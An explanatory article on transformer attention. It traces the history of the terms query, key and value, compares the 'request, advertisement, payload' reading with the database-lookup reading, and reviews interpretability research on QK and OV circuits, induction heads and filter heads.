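# Query, key and value as request, advertisement and payload in transformer attention

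## What are queries, keys and values, and where do the names come from?

Almost every large language model in use today is a transformer, a type of neural network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Its central operation, attention, makes the numbers that a model computes at one place in a text depend on the numbers at other places. To do this, the model computes three vectors (ordered lists of numbers) for each place: a query, a key and a value.

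Lecturers and popular writers often explain queries, keys and values as parts of an exchange. The query is a request for information, the key is an advertisement that a position has it, and the value is the message delivered from that position. This communicative reading is easy to remember, but it goes beyond the mathematics, because the formulas specify only how a model computes and combines the vectors. What the vectors represent, if anything, depends on training.

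### Tokens, positions and heads

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, such as words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A token's position is its place in the sequence. Attention connects positions, so two occurrences of "bank" in the same text can end up with quite different vectors.

The model assigns a vector to each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, so at any stage the vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Transformers alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer transforms the vector at each position separately, so information passes between positions only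 in the attention layers.

An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which computes weights between positions and uses them to add information from some positions to others. The heads run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, and work with vectors much shorter than the residual stream. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had eight heads per layer, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each, and a residual stream of 512. Milewski's *understanding attention in llms* (2025) lists 96 heads of 128 dimensions and a residual stream of 12,288 for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

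When an attention head computes an output for a position, that position is the destination, and the positions it draws on are the sources. Every position acts as both, so it has a query for when it is the destination and a key and a value for when it is a source.

### The computation in one head

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at position $i$. The head has three matrices, learned in training and identical at every position, which turn that vector into a query, a key and a value:

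$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \quad k_i = W_K x_i, \quad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The head then compares the query of destination $i$ with the key of each source $j$ by taking their dot product, that is, by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. It divides by the square root of $d_k$, the length of the query and key vectors, and the result is the attention score:

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$$

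Softmax, a function that turns a row of scores into positive weights summing to one, gives each source its attention weight:

$$A_{ij} = \exp(s_{ij}) / \sum_m \exp(s_{im})$$

The table of all these weights is the attention pattern. Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to their weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ converts the short result into a vector as long as the residual stream:

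$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \quad h_i = W_O r_i$$

The model adds $h_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$. (Real models also normalise their vectors around each layer, which these formulas leave out.)

Vaswani and colleagues explain the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ with a calculation. Suppose the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their dot product then has mean 0 and variance $d_k$, so with 64 dimensions a typical score is about 8 in magnitude. Scores that large push softmax towards giving one source nearly all the weight, which makes its gradients, the quantities that guide training, extremely small. They suspected this was why unscaled dot products did worse with long vectors.

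In a model that generates text from left to right, a destination may draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model enforces this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before softmax, which gives them a weight of zero.

The 2017 paper instead describes the last step as joining the results $r_i$ of all the heads end to end and multiplying the long vector by a single large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut this matrix into blocks, one per head, and get exactly the same sum, so we can speak of the output of a single head. They also multiply $W_Q$ with $W_K$ and $W_O$ with $W_V$ to divide a head into a QK circuit and an OV circuit. Many newer models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position (rotary position embedding, or RoPE) before taking the dot product.

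### A head small enough to work by hand

In this example, a head's queries, keys and values have two numbers each. The query already includes the division by $\sqrt{2}$, so the scores are plain dot products, and $W_O$ leaves its input unchanged. The destination's query is (2, 0), and there are three sources.

| Source | Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
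| Token 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.787 | (1, 0) | (0.787, 0) |
| Token 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.107 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.107) |
| Token 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.107 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Dividing each exponential by their total, 9.389, gives the weights. The output is the sum of the last column, about (0.787, 0.107).

The communicative reading fits these numbers. The query can be read as a request for the first coordinate, token 1's key points in that direction, and most of the output comes from token 1's value. But an exact lookup would have returned (1, 0), whereas here tokens 2 and 3 each receive more than a tenth of the weight despite scoring zero. Token 2 adds a small amount to the second coordinate of the output. Token 3's value is a vector of zeros, so its weight only reduces the contributions of the other two.

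### How the three names came together

Attention predates the terms query, key and value. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio set out to improve translation systems that encoded a whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. Their encoder produces a vector, which they call an annotation, for each source word. Before the decoder writes the next word of the translation, a small feed-forward network called the alignment model scores every annotation against the decoder's current state. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weighted sum of the annotations is called the context vector.

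The paper describes the same computation as above, except for the dot product and the separate projections, but it calls the process a "(soft-)search" and does not mention queries, keys or values. The source side didn't need two names because the alignment model scores the same vectors that go into the sum. Later writers added the names. *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019), for example, presents the encoder states as keys and the decoder state as the query.

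A month after that translation paper, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, described a network with an external memory, a matrix whose rows it can read and write. One way it finds rows is content-based addressing. The controller, the network in charge of the memory, emits a vector, which is compared with every row by cosine similarity. A softmax over the similarities determines how much of each row to read. Graves and colleagues call the emitted vector the "key vector", so here the key is the vector used to search. Each stored row is again both matched and returned. *Neural Turing Machines* also uses the word "head", by analogy with the read and write heads of Turing's imaginary machine. Within a few years, "key" had come to refer to the stored side of the comparison. *A Neural Turing Machine for Conditional Transition Graph Modeling* (2019), summarising the same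 mechanism, calls the emitted vector a "query" but keeps the letter $k$ for it.

*Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) uses all three names together. Its system answers questions about films, and the query begins as a question, such as who directed *Blade Runner*. Each memory slot pairs a key with a value. For a database entry, the key is the film together with the relation "directed by", and the value is Ridley Scott. For running text, one version uses a window of words as the key and the word at its centre as the value. The system scores the query against the keys, applies softmax and returns the weighted sum of the values. It then adds the result to the query and repeats the search with the updated query.

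Miller and colleagues recommend giving the key features that help match it to the question, and the value features that help match it to the answer. The terms are close to literal in this system, since people wrote the questions and decided what went into each key and value. Separating keys from values also improved accuracy. Working from the database, the key-value version answered 93.9 per cent of questions correctly, against 78.5 per cent for the older memory network, which stores each fact as an undivided entry.

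In *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling* (2017), Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues brought the split into language modelling for a different reason. Their baseline used one output vector per token to predict the next word, compute the attention weights and carry content for later predictions. They suspected that this made training harder, so they divided the vector into parts. On Wikipedia text, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) fell from 82.0 to 78.2 with separate keys and values, and to 75.8 with a third part reserved for prediction. The model still has no separate query and instead compares the current token's key with the keys of earlier tokens. The gain is only weak evidence about long-range retrieval, since the model attended mostly to the last five outputs, and a network that just joined parts of the last three reached 75.9.

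Four months later, Vaswani and colleagues gave the definition that textbooks now repeat. They define attention as a mapping from "a query and a set of key-value pairs to an output", all of them vectors. The output is a weighted sum of the values, and a "compatibility function" of the query with each key sets the weights. Some later papers, among them *Distance-based Self-Attention Network for Natural Language Inference* (2017), credit them with introducing query, key and value, although Miller and colleagues had used all three a year before. The transformer changed where the vectors come from. Miller and colleagues' system passed question, keys and values through one shared matrix. The transformer has a separate learned matrix for each role in each head, and in self-attention it applies all of them to the same sequence of vectors. The names remained in use, although they had been nearly literal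 only when engineers decided what a key should contain and a person asked the question.

The original transformer kept one arrangement closer to the old one. In its encoder-decoder layers, the queries come from the translation in progress, and what the paper calls the "memory keys and values" come from the encoded source sentence. Most current language models have no separate encoder and use only self-attention.

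### Looking up, or asking and sending

Writers use two vocabularies to explain the formulas. The older one comes from databases and dictionaries, where a query is the search term, a key is an address, and a value is what the system stores there. Teachers and researchers still use it. In *Intro to Machine Learning*, a lecture course at MIT, Shen (2026) begins with a small English-French dictionary in which "apple" leads to "pomme", then tries "orange", which the dictionary lacks, and presents attention as a "soft" version of the look-up. In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) describes the same addresses and contents before proposing another account, in which queries and keys define roles, such as subject or object, and values hold whatever fills them.

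Some readers find the borrowed terms unhelpful. *Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (2026) opens with the complaint of a reader trained in statistics and linguistics that "Linguists do not speak about 'keys'". Zhang (2026), in *QV May Be Enough*, also finds the names closer to database management than to linguistics and regards the precise roles of the three vectors as an open question. When Zhang removed the key from a small three-layer translation model and used the value in both roles, validation accuracy fell only from 70.6 to 70.1 per cent. One small model is limited evidence, but the result suggests that separate keys and values are useful rather than necessary.

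The newer vocabulary describes an exchange between parties. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave one of its best-known versions in a Stanford lecture on transformers. He treats attention as the network's communication phase and pictures positions as nodes in a graph that pass messages along its edges. Each node's query represents what it is looking for, its key what it has, and its value what it will communicate. Karpathy pairs this description with a short program that computes the same dot products, softmax and weighted sum given above, so the language of messages interprets the standard computation without changing it.

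The version best known to general readers dates from July 2023, when Lee and Trott called attention "a matchmaking service for words" in *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*. In their description, each word makes one checklist of what it seeks (the query) and another of what it is (the key). In their example, "John wants his bank to cash the", the query for "his" might amount to "I'm seeking: a noun describing a male person", and the key for "John" to a statement that it is such a noun. The network detects the match and moves information from "John" to "his". They add that the network, not the words, performs these steps. They present the example as hypothetical, so it illustrates the idea but is not evidence about any actual head. Their account of the match names only the query and key vectors. When Willison (2023) quoted the passage on his weblog, he inserted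 "[the value vector]" after "information".

Teaching material often describes keys as advertisements. In leerob's *Attention*, an online explainer, a key "advertises what it offers". The *LLM literacy series*, a set of teaching pages at the University of New Mexico, describes every token as asking a question, posting an advertisement and preparing a contribution, all at once. McCormick (2025) merges the value and output matrices and calls the resulting vector the "message" that a token will communicate if selected, a term he takes from graph neural networks.

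These writers differ on who is communicating. For Karpathy, and for Lee and Trott, the exchange is between positions. Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream a "communication channel" between layers, which add to a shared vector and read from it. They describe an attention head more plainly, as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, models inference as an "auction of ideas" in which components such as attention heads bid to influence the answer. The paper describes this setting as an idealisation. The bidders are parts of the network with private knowledge, whereas the parties in the matchmaking story are words with checklists.

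### What each label asserts

Calling the query a request implies that the destination alone determines it. The formula guarantees this, since $q_i$ depends only on $x_i$. The name also implies that the query specifies a kind of source, such as "a noun describing a male person". The formula doesn't guarantee this, because the head uses the query only by multiplying it with keys.

The label "advertisement" likewise fits partly by construction, because a source computes its key without any input from the destination, and the same key is compared with every query. But the label also implies that the key describes what the source will deliver. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ are separate, and no term in the formulas makes a key agree with its value. The lookup vocabulary implies less, since a key can lead to the right value without describing it, just as a library's shelf mark can lead to the right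 book without describing its contents.

"Payload" implies that the value is content belonging to the source and that the destination receives it. The formula again supports part of this claim, because every destination draws on the same $v_j$ from a given source and only the weight differs. The head computes the value from the source alone, whether or not any destination gives it weight. "Contribution prepared in advance" is therefore more accurate than the usual description, which Milewski reports as a vector querying the context and the context responding, since that suggests a reply composed for whoever asked. The destination also doesn't receive each payload separately. In the toy head it receives (0.787, 0.107), a single vector that combines the three weighted values without recording which token supplied which part.

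## What does splitting a head into QK and OV circuits show?

Two of a head's four matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, affect only the attention weights. The other two, $W_V$ and $W_O$, affect only what each source contributes once it has a weight. Elhage and colleagues merge each pair into a single matrix, so the QK matrix determines where the head takes information from and the OV matrix determines what information it moves. Merging doesn't change the head's output, but queries, keys and values no longer appear in the formulas.

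### From four matrices to two

Substituting $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and $k_j = W_K x_j$ into the dot product of a query and a key gives

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$$

The raised $T$, for transpose, swaps rows and columns, which lets us write a dot product as a matrix multiplication. $W_Q^T$ and $W_K$ now stand next to each other, so we can multiply them in advance to get one matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$. If $x$ stands for the residual stream vectors at all positions, the attention pattern is

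$$A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)$$

The QK circuit computes the attention score, which is the expression inside the softmax. The query and key matrices can absorb the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the destination's vector when the source's vector is fixed, and vice versa. Doubling either vector doubles the score, and doubling both quadruples it.

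The output works out in a similar way. The weights $A_{ij}$ are ordinary numbers, so $W_O$ can move inside the sum:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j = \sum_j A_{ij} \, W_O W_V x_j$$

The OV circuit depends on the product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues write the head's output at all positions as $h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\,x$, where $\otimes$ means that the two matrices act on different sides of the data. $A$ mixes vectors across positions, and $W_O W_V$ transforms the vector at each position separately. The two steps can come in either order, because averaging the vectors and then transforming the result gives the same output as transforming them and then averaging.

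Both merged matrices are large but have low rank. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, the residual stream has 512 dimensions and each head has 64, so $W_{QK}$ is a 512-by-512 matrix with 262,144 entries. It is the product of a 512-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-512 matrix, so its rank is at most 64, and at most 64 dimensions of each vector affect the comparison. The two smaller matrices have 65,536 entries in total, a quarter as many. For this reason models never compute with the merged matrices, which Elhage and colleagues say would be "horribly inefficient". McCormick, in *Patterns and Messages*, adds that a model using them to generate text would also have to store much longer vectors for every earlier token.

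McCormick also quotes a passage in which the original paper describes keys, queries and values as "intermediate results in the computation of the low-rank matrices" and suggests that it can be useful to describe transformers without them. Strictly speaking, the three vectors arise when a model applies the matrices to the residual stream.

### Holding the pattern fixed

The output $h_i$ is a weighted sum of the vectors $W_{OV} x_j$, so it is linear in the sources if we hold the attention weights $A_{ij}$ constant. Adding a vector $\delta$ to $x_j$ then changes the output by $A_{ij} W_{OV}\,\delta$, whatever the other sources contain. This no longer holds if the attention weights can vary, because $x_j$ also determines a key, and softmax makes every weight depend on every key.

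The toy head from the previous section, with its query of (2, 0), illustrates the difference. We first double the value of token 1, then restore it and double the key instead, keeping everything else fixed.

| Change to token 1 | Weights of tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 | (0.787, 0.107) |
| Value from (1, 0) to (2, 0) | 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 | (1.574, 0.107) |
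| Key from (1, 0) to (2, 0) | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | (0.965, 0.018) |

Doubling token 1's value doubles that token's contribution and leaves the attention weights unchanged. Doubling token 1's key raises its weight by less than a quarter and cuts token 2's contribution to about a sixth of what it was, although token 2's key and value have not changed.

Changing the token at that position in the text would normally change both the key and the value, because both are computed from $x_1$.

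Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment that isolates the OV side. They run the model once, record every head's attention pattern, then run it again with each head forced to use its recorded pattern. In a model made only of attention layers, the final scores for the next token (the logits) are then a linear function of the input tokens, and one can trace each token's contribution through the network by multiplying matrices. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls freezing attention patterns "a standard approach" and uses it on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

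The linear result for the whole model depends on some simplifications. Elhage and colleagues studied models without the nonlinear feed-forward layers, and set aside biases and layer normalisation. Biases, the constants a layer adds to its results, cause little difficulty because one can treat them as weights on an extra input that always equals one. Layer normalisation rescales each residual stream vector before a layer uses it. Most of this operation is fixed and can merge into the neighbouring matrices, but the scaling factor depends on the vector, so a change to $x_j$ alters the scale as well as the content. Ameisen and colleagues therefore hold the normalisation factors fixed along with the attention patterns. They also replace the feed-forward layers with a trained approximation built from features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that tend to represent something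 describable.

### The same contribution for every destination

In a model with one attention layer and nothing else, the inputs to a head are token vectors, so multiplying out each circuit gives a table over the vocabulary. The QK table gives a score for every pair of destination and source tokens. The OV table shows how much each source token, if attended to, raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

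Elhage and colleagues searched these tables for large entries and read them as "skip-trigrams", which consist of a source token, a later destination token and the next token that the head makes more likely. Many involve copying. Tokenizers often store " Ralph", with its leading space, as one token, but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph". The researchers used the eigenvalues of the expanded OV matrix as a rough measure of copying. A positive eigenvalue indicates a combination of tokens that raises its own probability. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying, though the researchers warn that positive eigenvalues do not prove it.

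The tables also reveal a limitation. For a source $a$, a destination $b$ and a possible next token $c$, the effect of one head has roughly the form

$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c)$$

The first factor comes from the QK circuit and the second from the OV circuit. The first is only approximate, because an attention weight also depends on the other source tokens in the text. Neither factor depends on both $b$ and $c$.

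Consider the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose that "in" and "at" each give "keep" an attention weight of 0.5, and that the OV circuit would add 2 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay" if "keep" had a weight of 1. The head then adds 1 to both logits after either "in" or "at". This supports the correct phrases, but it also makes the errors "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Changing the weights doesn't help, because they scale the additions to both logits equally.

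Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in their one-layer models, although they chose the published examples partly because they were interesting. They did not measure how much the errors hurt the models' predictions, and they left open whether larger models make them too. A model with several heads could avoid the errors by assigning the two phrases to different heads, but a single head that handles both cannot, because every destination receives the same value from "keep".

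### Induction heads

Models with two attention layers can do something more elaborate using what Elhage and colleagues call induction heads. When a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head raises the probability that B will follow. The language of requests and advertisements describes this behavior unusually well.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the simplest version of the mechanism, a head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it. At "Sally", this previous-token head adds a vector to the residual stream that encodes "preceded by Aunt". The induction head, in the second layer, computes the key for "Sally" partly from this vector. The query at the second "Aunt" matches this key, so the position of "Sally" gets a high attention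 weight. The OV circuit then copies the identity of the token at that position and raises the logit of "Sally".

Write $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the original vectors of the two tokens. After the first layer, the residual stream at B is roughly

$$x_B = e_B + W_{OV}^{prev} e_A$$

and the score between the second A and this position contains the term

$$e_A^T \, W_{QK}^{ind} \, W_{OV}^{prev} \, e_A$$

The mechanism requires this term to be large when the same token appears at both ends. It also requires $W_{OV}^{ind} e_B$ to raise the logit of B.

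Elhage and colleagues tested the account in two ways. They gave a model sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token. They also computed the eigenvalues of both matrix products. These should be mostly positive if the QK product matches tokens with themselves and the OV product copies them, and both sets were strongly positive for the induction heads.

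In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah, one of the original paper's authors, restates the mechanism in terms of features. A previous-token head turns a feature X into prev(X), and an induction head's OV circuit turns X into say(X), a feature that leads the model to output X. Olah paraphrases the QK circuit as "If the query token is X, we want a key preceded by X". This is very close to the communicative reading, in which the query at "Aunt" requests a token that followed "Aunt", the key at "Sally" advertises that "Sally" did, and the value delivers "Sally".

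Even here, though, the advertisement does not describe the payload. The key at "Sally" carries information about the previous token, while the value carries information about "Sally" itself. The two draw on different terms of the sum in the equation for $x_B$. An induction head would be useless if its keys described its values, because a model that could already form a query for "Sally" would not need the head to find it. The lookup vocabulary fits this case better.

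The advertisement also depends on an earlier head. Elhage and colleagues call such dependence composition and distinguish three types according to where the earlier head's output enters the later head:

| Type | The earlier head's output enters the later head's | Matrix product | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | queries | $(W_{QK}^{later})^T W_{OV}^{earlier}$ | changes the attention pattern |
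| K-composition | keys | $W_{QK}^{later} W_{OV}^{earlier}$ | changes the attention pattern |
| V-composition | values | $W_{OV}^{later} W_{OV}^{earlier}$ | changes what the head moves |

An induction head relies on K-composition. V-composition is simpler because, with the attention patterns fixed, two heads in sequence act like one "virtual" head. Its pattern is the product of their patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head moves information two positions. Q-composition and K-composition do not reduce to a single head because the earlier head's output passes through the later head's softmax.

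To estimate how strongly two heads compose, Elhage and colleagues measured the size of the matrix product relative to the sizes of its factors, then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In their two-layer model, they at first found substantial composition only between the previous-token head and the induction heads. After they later corrected a programming error, that link was still central, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the mechanism was more complicated than their original diagram showed.

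Induction heads also matter in much larger models. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, disabled a small number of them in the open models Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32 per cent, to near chance. Because they disabled each head as a whole, we can't tell which part of the effect came from the keys and which from the values.

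### Why a head attends where it does

Freezing the attention patterns removes the explanation of how an induction head chooses where to attend, which is what makes the head interesting. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the "Aunt Sally" example with frozen patterns, their diagram linked the earlier "Sally" directly to the output "Sally". It showed no role for "Aunt", even though the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" was repeated.

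The gap matters more when we can't guess the answer. Ameisen and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, offering 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model chose B. The diagram traced this choice to features on the tokens after the label "B", but left out how the model picked 1945 over the other years. They found many prompts on which this omission made their diagrams "essentially useless".

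A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to the QK circuit. They approximate the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. Because the attention score is bilinear, it then splits into a sum over pairs of features, one at the destination and one at the source, plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. For "Aunt Sally", the important heads responded partly to names in general and partly to a feature on "Sally" that marks the name of an aunt or uncle.

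They then changed that feature only where it entered the keys of the relevant heads, about 3 to 10 per cent of all the heads in the model. As they reduced it, Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts. The OV circuits of those heads still received the original "Sally" vector, so the experiment is good evidence that the content of the keys determined whether the heads copied the name. However, the method only explains individual scores. An attention weight also depends on the scores of competing positions, and the researchers still had to look for those influences by hand.

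Researchers disagree about which half of a head is harder to understand. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, calls the QK pattern "a readable *where*" and the OV path "the opaque *what*". One can plot a pattern to see which tokens a head attends to, but a value is a list of numbers with no evident meaning. Oskin gave a conventional model with 125 million parameters the words "It was the best of times, it was the", and it continued with "worst". Several feed-forward outputs corresponded to recognisable groups of words, such as superlatives, but the attention heads' outputs favoured unrelated tokens, with "worst" ranked below 44,000th. To address this, Oskin redesigns the value so that each number lies between 0 and 1 and can indicate whether some feature is present.

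Researchers at Anthropic place the difficulty in the QK circuit. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, call the formation of attention patterns the "core remaining problem", although they also report evidence that trained models couple what a head moves with where it attends. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a rhyming text, one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The pattern is visible but at first makes no sense, because "gleam" has not occurred before. Feature analysis showed that the query side represented an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and the key side represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The head was doing induction on sounds instead of words, and its OV circuit simply copied the line break.

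They found a similar division in the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. In every example they examined, the OV circuit copied whatever the attended position held, while the QK circuit matched several kinds of content that the model had marked as relevant.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Oskin is right that an attention pattern is easy to observe, but *HeadVis* shows that the pattern may explain little. The claim that values are opaque also depends on how they are read. Oskin's illustration translates a head's output directly into vocabulary, which Oskin blames for the poor results. Luger and colleagues had a dictionary of 10 million learned features, which made the copying easy to see. But they studied only a handful of heads and chose some because they looked interpretable, so their results don't establish that OV circuits are simple in general.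 The Anthropic view is stronger on why information moved from one position to another, because a plotted pattern doesn't show the reason.

### No boundary between request and advertisement

Splitting a head into QK and OV circuits separates where the head attends from what it moves, but it does not separate request from advertisement. We can specify what a source would contribute, $W_{OV} x_j$, without mentioning any destination. The QK circuit gives only a score for each pair of positions, with no such independent quantity for either the source or the destination. Many different pairs of query and key matrices would give the same scores. McCormick's version of attention therefore has two terms, "pattern" and "message", instead of request, advertisement and payload.

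*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* points out that finding the features in a head's queries and keys separately would not explain how the two interact. A researcher could have a full list of each and still not know which keys matter to which queries.

Kamath and colleagues give an example where the pairing matters. They changed the aunt's name to "Mary Sue" and ended the prompt at "Aunt Mary", which Claude continued with "Sue". Features for "Mary" on the query side interacted with features for "token after Mary" on the key side. Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle on both sides interacted with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt or uncle, contributed little. The query and key therefore matched in at least two separate ways, and the score was the sum of these matches and smaller contributions, such as a general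 bias towards names.

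## Have requests, addresses and payloads been found in trained models?

The formulas don't specify what a head's queries, keys and values represent, so evidence for the communicative reading has to come from trained models. Several groups have looked for it by changing vectors while a model runs. One group speaks of pointers and addresses, and others speak of predicates (conditions that an item must meet), features or signals. Their experiments are relevant to four tests of this reading.

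| Test | What the researcher does | Result that supports the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Separate change | Alters the query, the key or the value and leaves the other two alone | Each change has its own distinct effect |
| Transfer | Moves a query into a run on another text | The head selects what the first text asked for, from among the new sources |
| Specificity | Makes unrelated or random changes of similar size | Little happens |
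| Delivery | Alters the value at the attended source | The answer changes but the choice of source does not |

Part of the delivery test follows from the formulas, because a value does not affect the attention weights of its own head. It takes experiments to find out whether the model's answer follows the value.

An attention map, which plots a head's attention pattern, is not enough for any of these tests, because it records a run in which nobody changed anything. It doesn't show why a source received its weight or whether that weight affected the head's output (token 3 in the toy head had some weight but a value of zeros). The map also looks the same whether the head selected the right word itself or an earlier layer had already marked that word as right.

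### Moving a query to another list

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) ran the transfer test on Llama-70B, Meta's open 80-layer model. A typical prompt lists "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", asks for the fruit and ends with "Answer:". At the final colon, certain heads in the middle layers attend to "Peach". The researchers saved the query one of these heads computed there. They then ran the model on a different list, with a request for a vehicle, and replaced the head's query with the saved one. Replacing a vector with the corresponding one from another run is called patching. The head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list.

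Patching one head often did not change the model's answer, because other heads with the same function still selected the vehicle. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore used an optimisation procedure, with a penalty to keep the set small, to find heads whose queries made the model choose the fruit when patched at the same time. For requests about types of object, the procedure selected 79 heads, less than 2 per cent of the total. They call these filter heads, after the programming function that keeps only the list items meeting a condition.

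The 79 heads that attended most strongly to the correct item had less effect on the answer than the heads chosen by this procedure.

Their main measure, causality, is the share of trials in which the patched model ranks the item that fits the transferred request above every other item in the list. The correct answers to the two original prompts and the target item are always three different words, so repeating an old answer never counts as a success. Each score below comes from 512 trials, all on prompts that the unpatched model answered correctly.

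| What the request was about | Causality |
|---|---|
| Object category | 0.863 |
| Person's profession | 0.836 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 |
| Person's nationality | 0.504 |
| Rhyme | 0.041 |

The optimisation used only object categories, so the high score for professions shows that the same heads also handle requests such as "find the actor". The lower scores for nationalities and landmarks may be due to the keys, because a query for a nationality can match a name only if the vector at that name already contains the nationality. When the prompt began with an instruction to recall the people's nationalities, causality rose from 0.504 to 0.625, and a similar instruction raised the landmark score to 0.670. The near-zero score for rhymes suggests that the model finds them in some other way.

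The effect is also largely specific to filter heads. Patching the queries of 79 random heads gave a causality score of 0.00, and heads that earlier researchers had linked to other functions, such as recognising a task from examples, scored no higher than 0.08. The researchers also disabled the filter heads by restricting the final token's attention in those heads to the start-of-text marker. Accuracy at picking an item by category fell from 100 to 22.5 per cent, but only to 99.6 per cent when they disabled random heads instead.

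### Is the query a condition or an answer?

Sen Sharma and colleagues took queries from prompts that asked for a fruit but listed none. Causality was still 0.80, so the query must represent something closer to the condition "is a fruit" than to a particular fruit. If the first prompt had listed "Plum" as its answer, the transfer could be explained without any request, because the saved query might simply have contained "Plum", which resembles "Apple" more than it resembles "Watch".

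They also added a query for fruit to a query for vehicles and patched in the sum. The model then selected the one item that was either a fruit or a vehicle in 65 per cent of trials. We would expect this from a bilinear score, because the score of a summed query is the sum of the two separate scores, so an item that matches either query scores higher than one that matches neither.

However, the queries carried a position as well as a condition. In some failed trials, the model chose the item whose place in the new list matched the correct answer's place in the old one. The researchers reduced this effect by averaging queries over several versions of the first prompt, with the answer in a different place each time, which raised causality by 7 to 10 percentage points. The main scores are for these averaged queries, which carry less information about position than the queries the model computes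 in a single run.

Averaged queries transferred well between languages. Sen Sharma and colleagues moved queries between English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai in Google's open model Gemma-27B, and every combination scored between 0.76 and 0.85. Transfer between tasks was less consistent. The heads found on the basic task also worked when the model had to pick the first or last item of a given type. But queries taken from those two tasks did poorly on other tasks, perhaps because they combined the condition with the instruction to take the first or last match.

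### Swapping the keys

To test the keys, the researchers patched in the query for a fruit as before, then swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item within the filter heads. If the items were "peach" and "phone", the key at "phone" now came from "peach", but the values stayed where they were. The model chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 trials, a causality of 0.783.

This experiment separates the advertisement from the payload. The heads attended to the position with the fruit's key, and the model answered with the word there, although it wasn't a fruit. The researchers changed the queries and keys separately, and each change had the predicted effect, so filter heads pass the test of separate change for the request and the advertisement.

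The payload is less certain. Sen Sharma and colleagues also patched the heads' outputs between two prompts that had the same items in different orders. This raised the scores of both the item selected in the first prompt and the item that took its place in the second. The heads seem to write both the item and its place in the list, though the researchers call the findings "somewhat inconclusive". Filter heads in earlier layers may also pass the request on to later ones. So when the model answered "phone" after the key swap, the heads may have copied the word or supplied its place in the list for a later head to look up.

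### When the question comes first

All these results depend on the question coming after the list. When the question comes first, the model is equally accurate, but moving a query from one prompt to another has almost no effect. In Gemma-27B, the causality score drops from 0.824 to 0.055.

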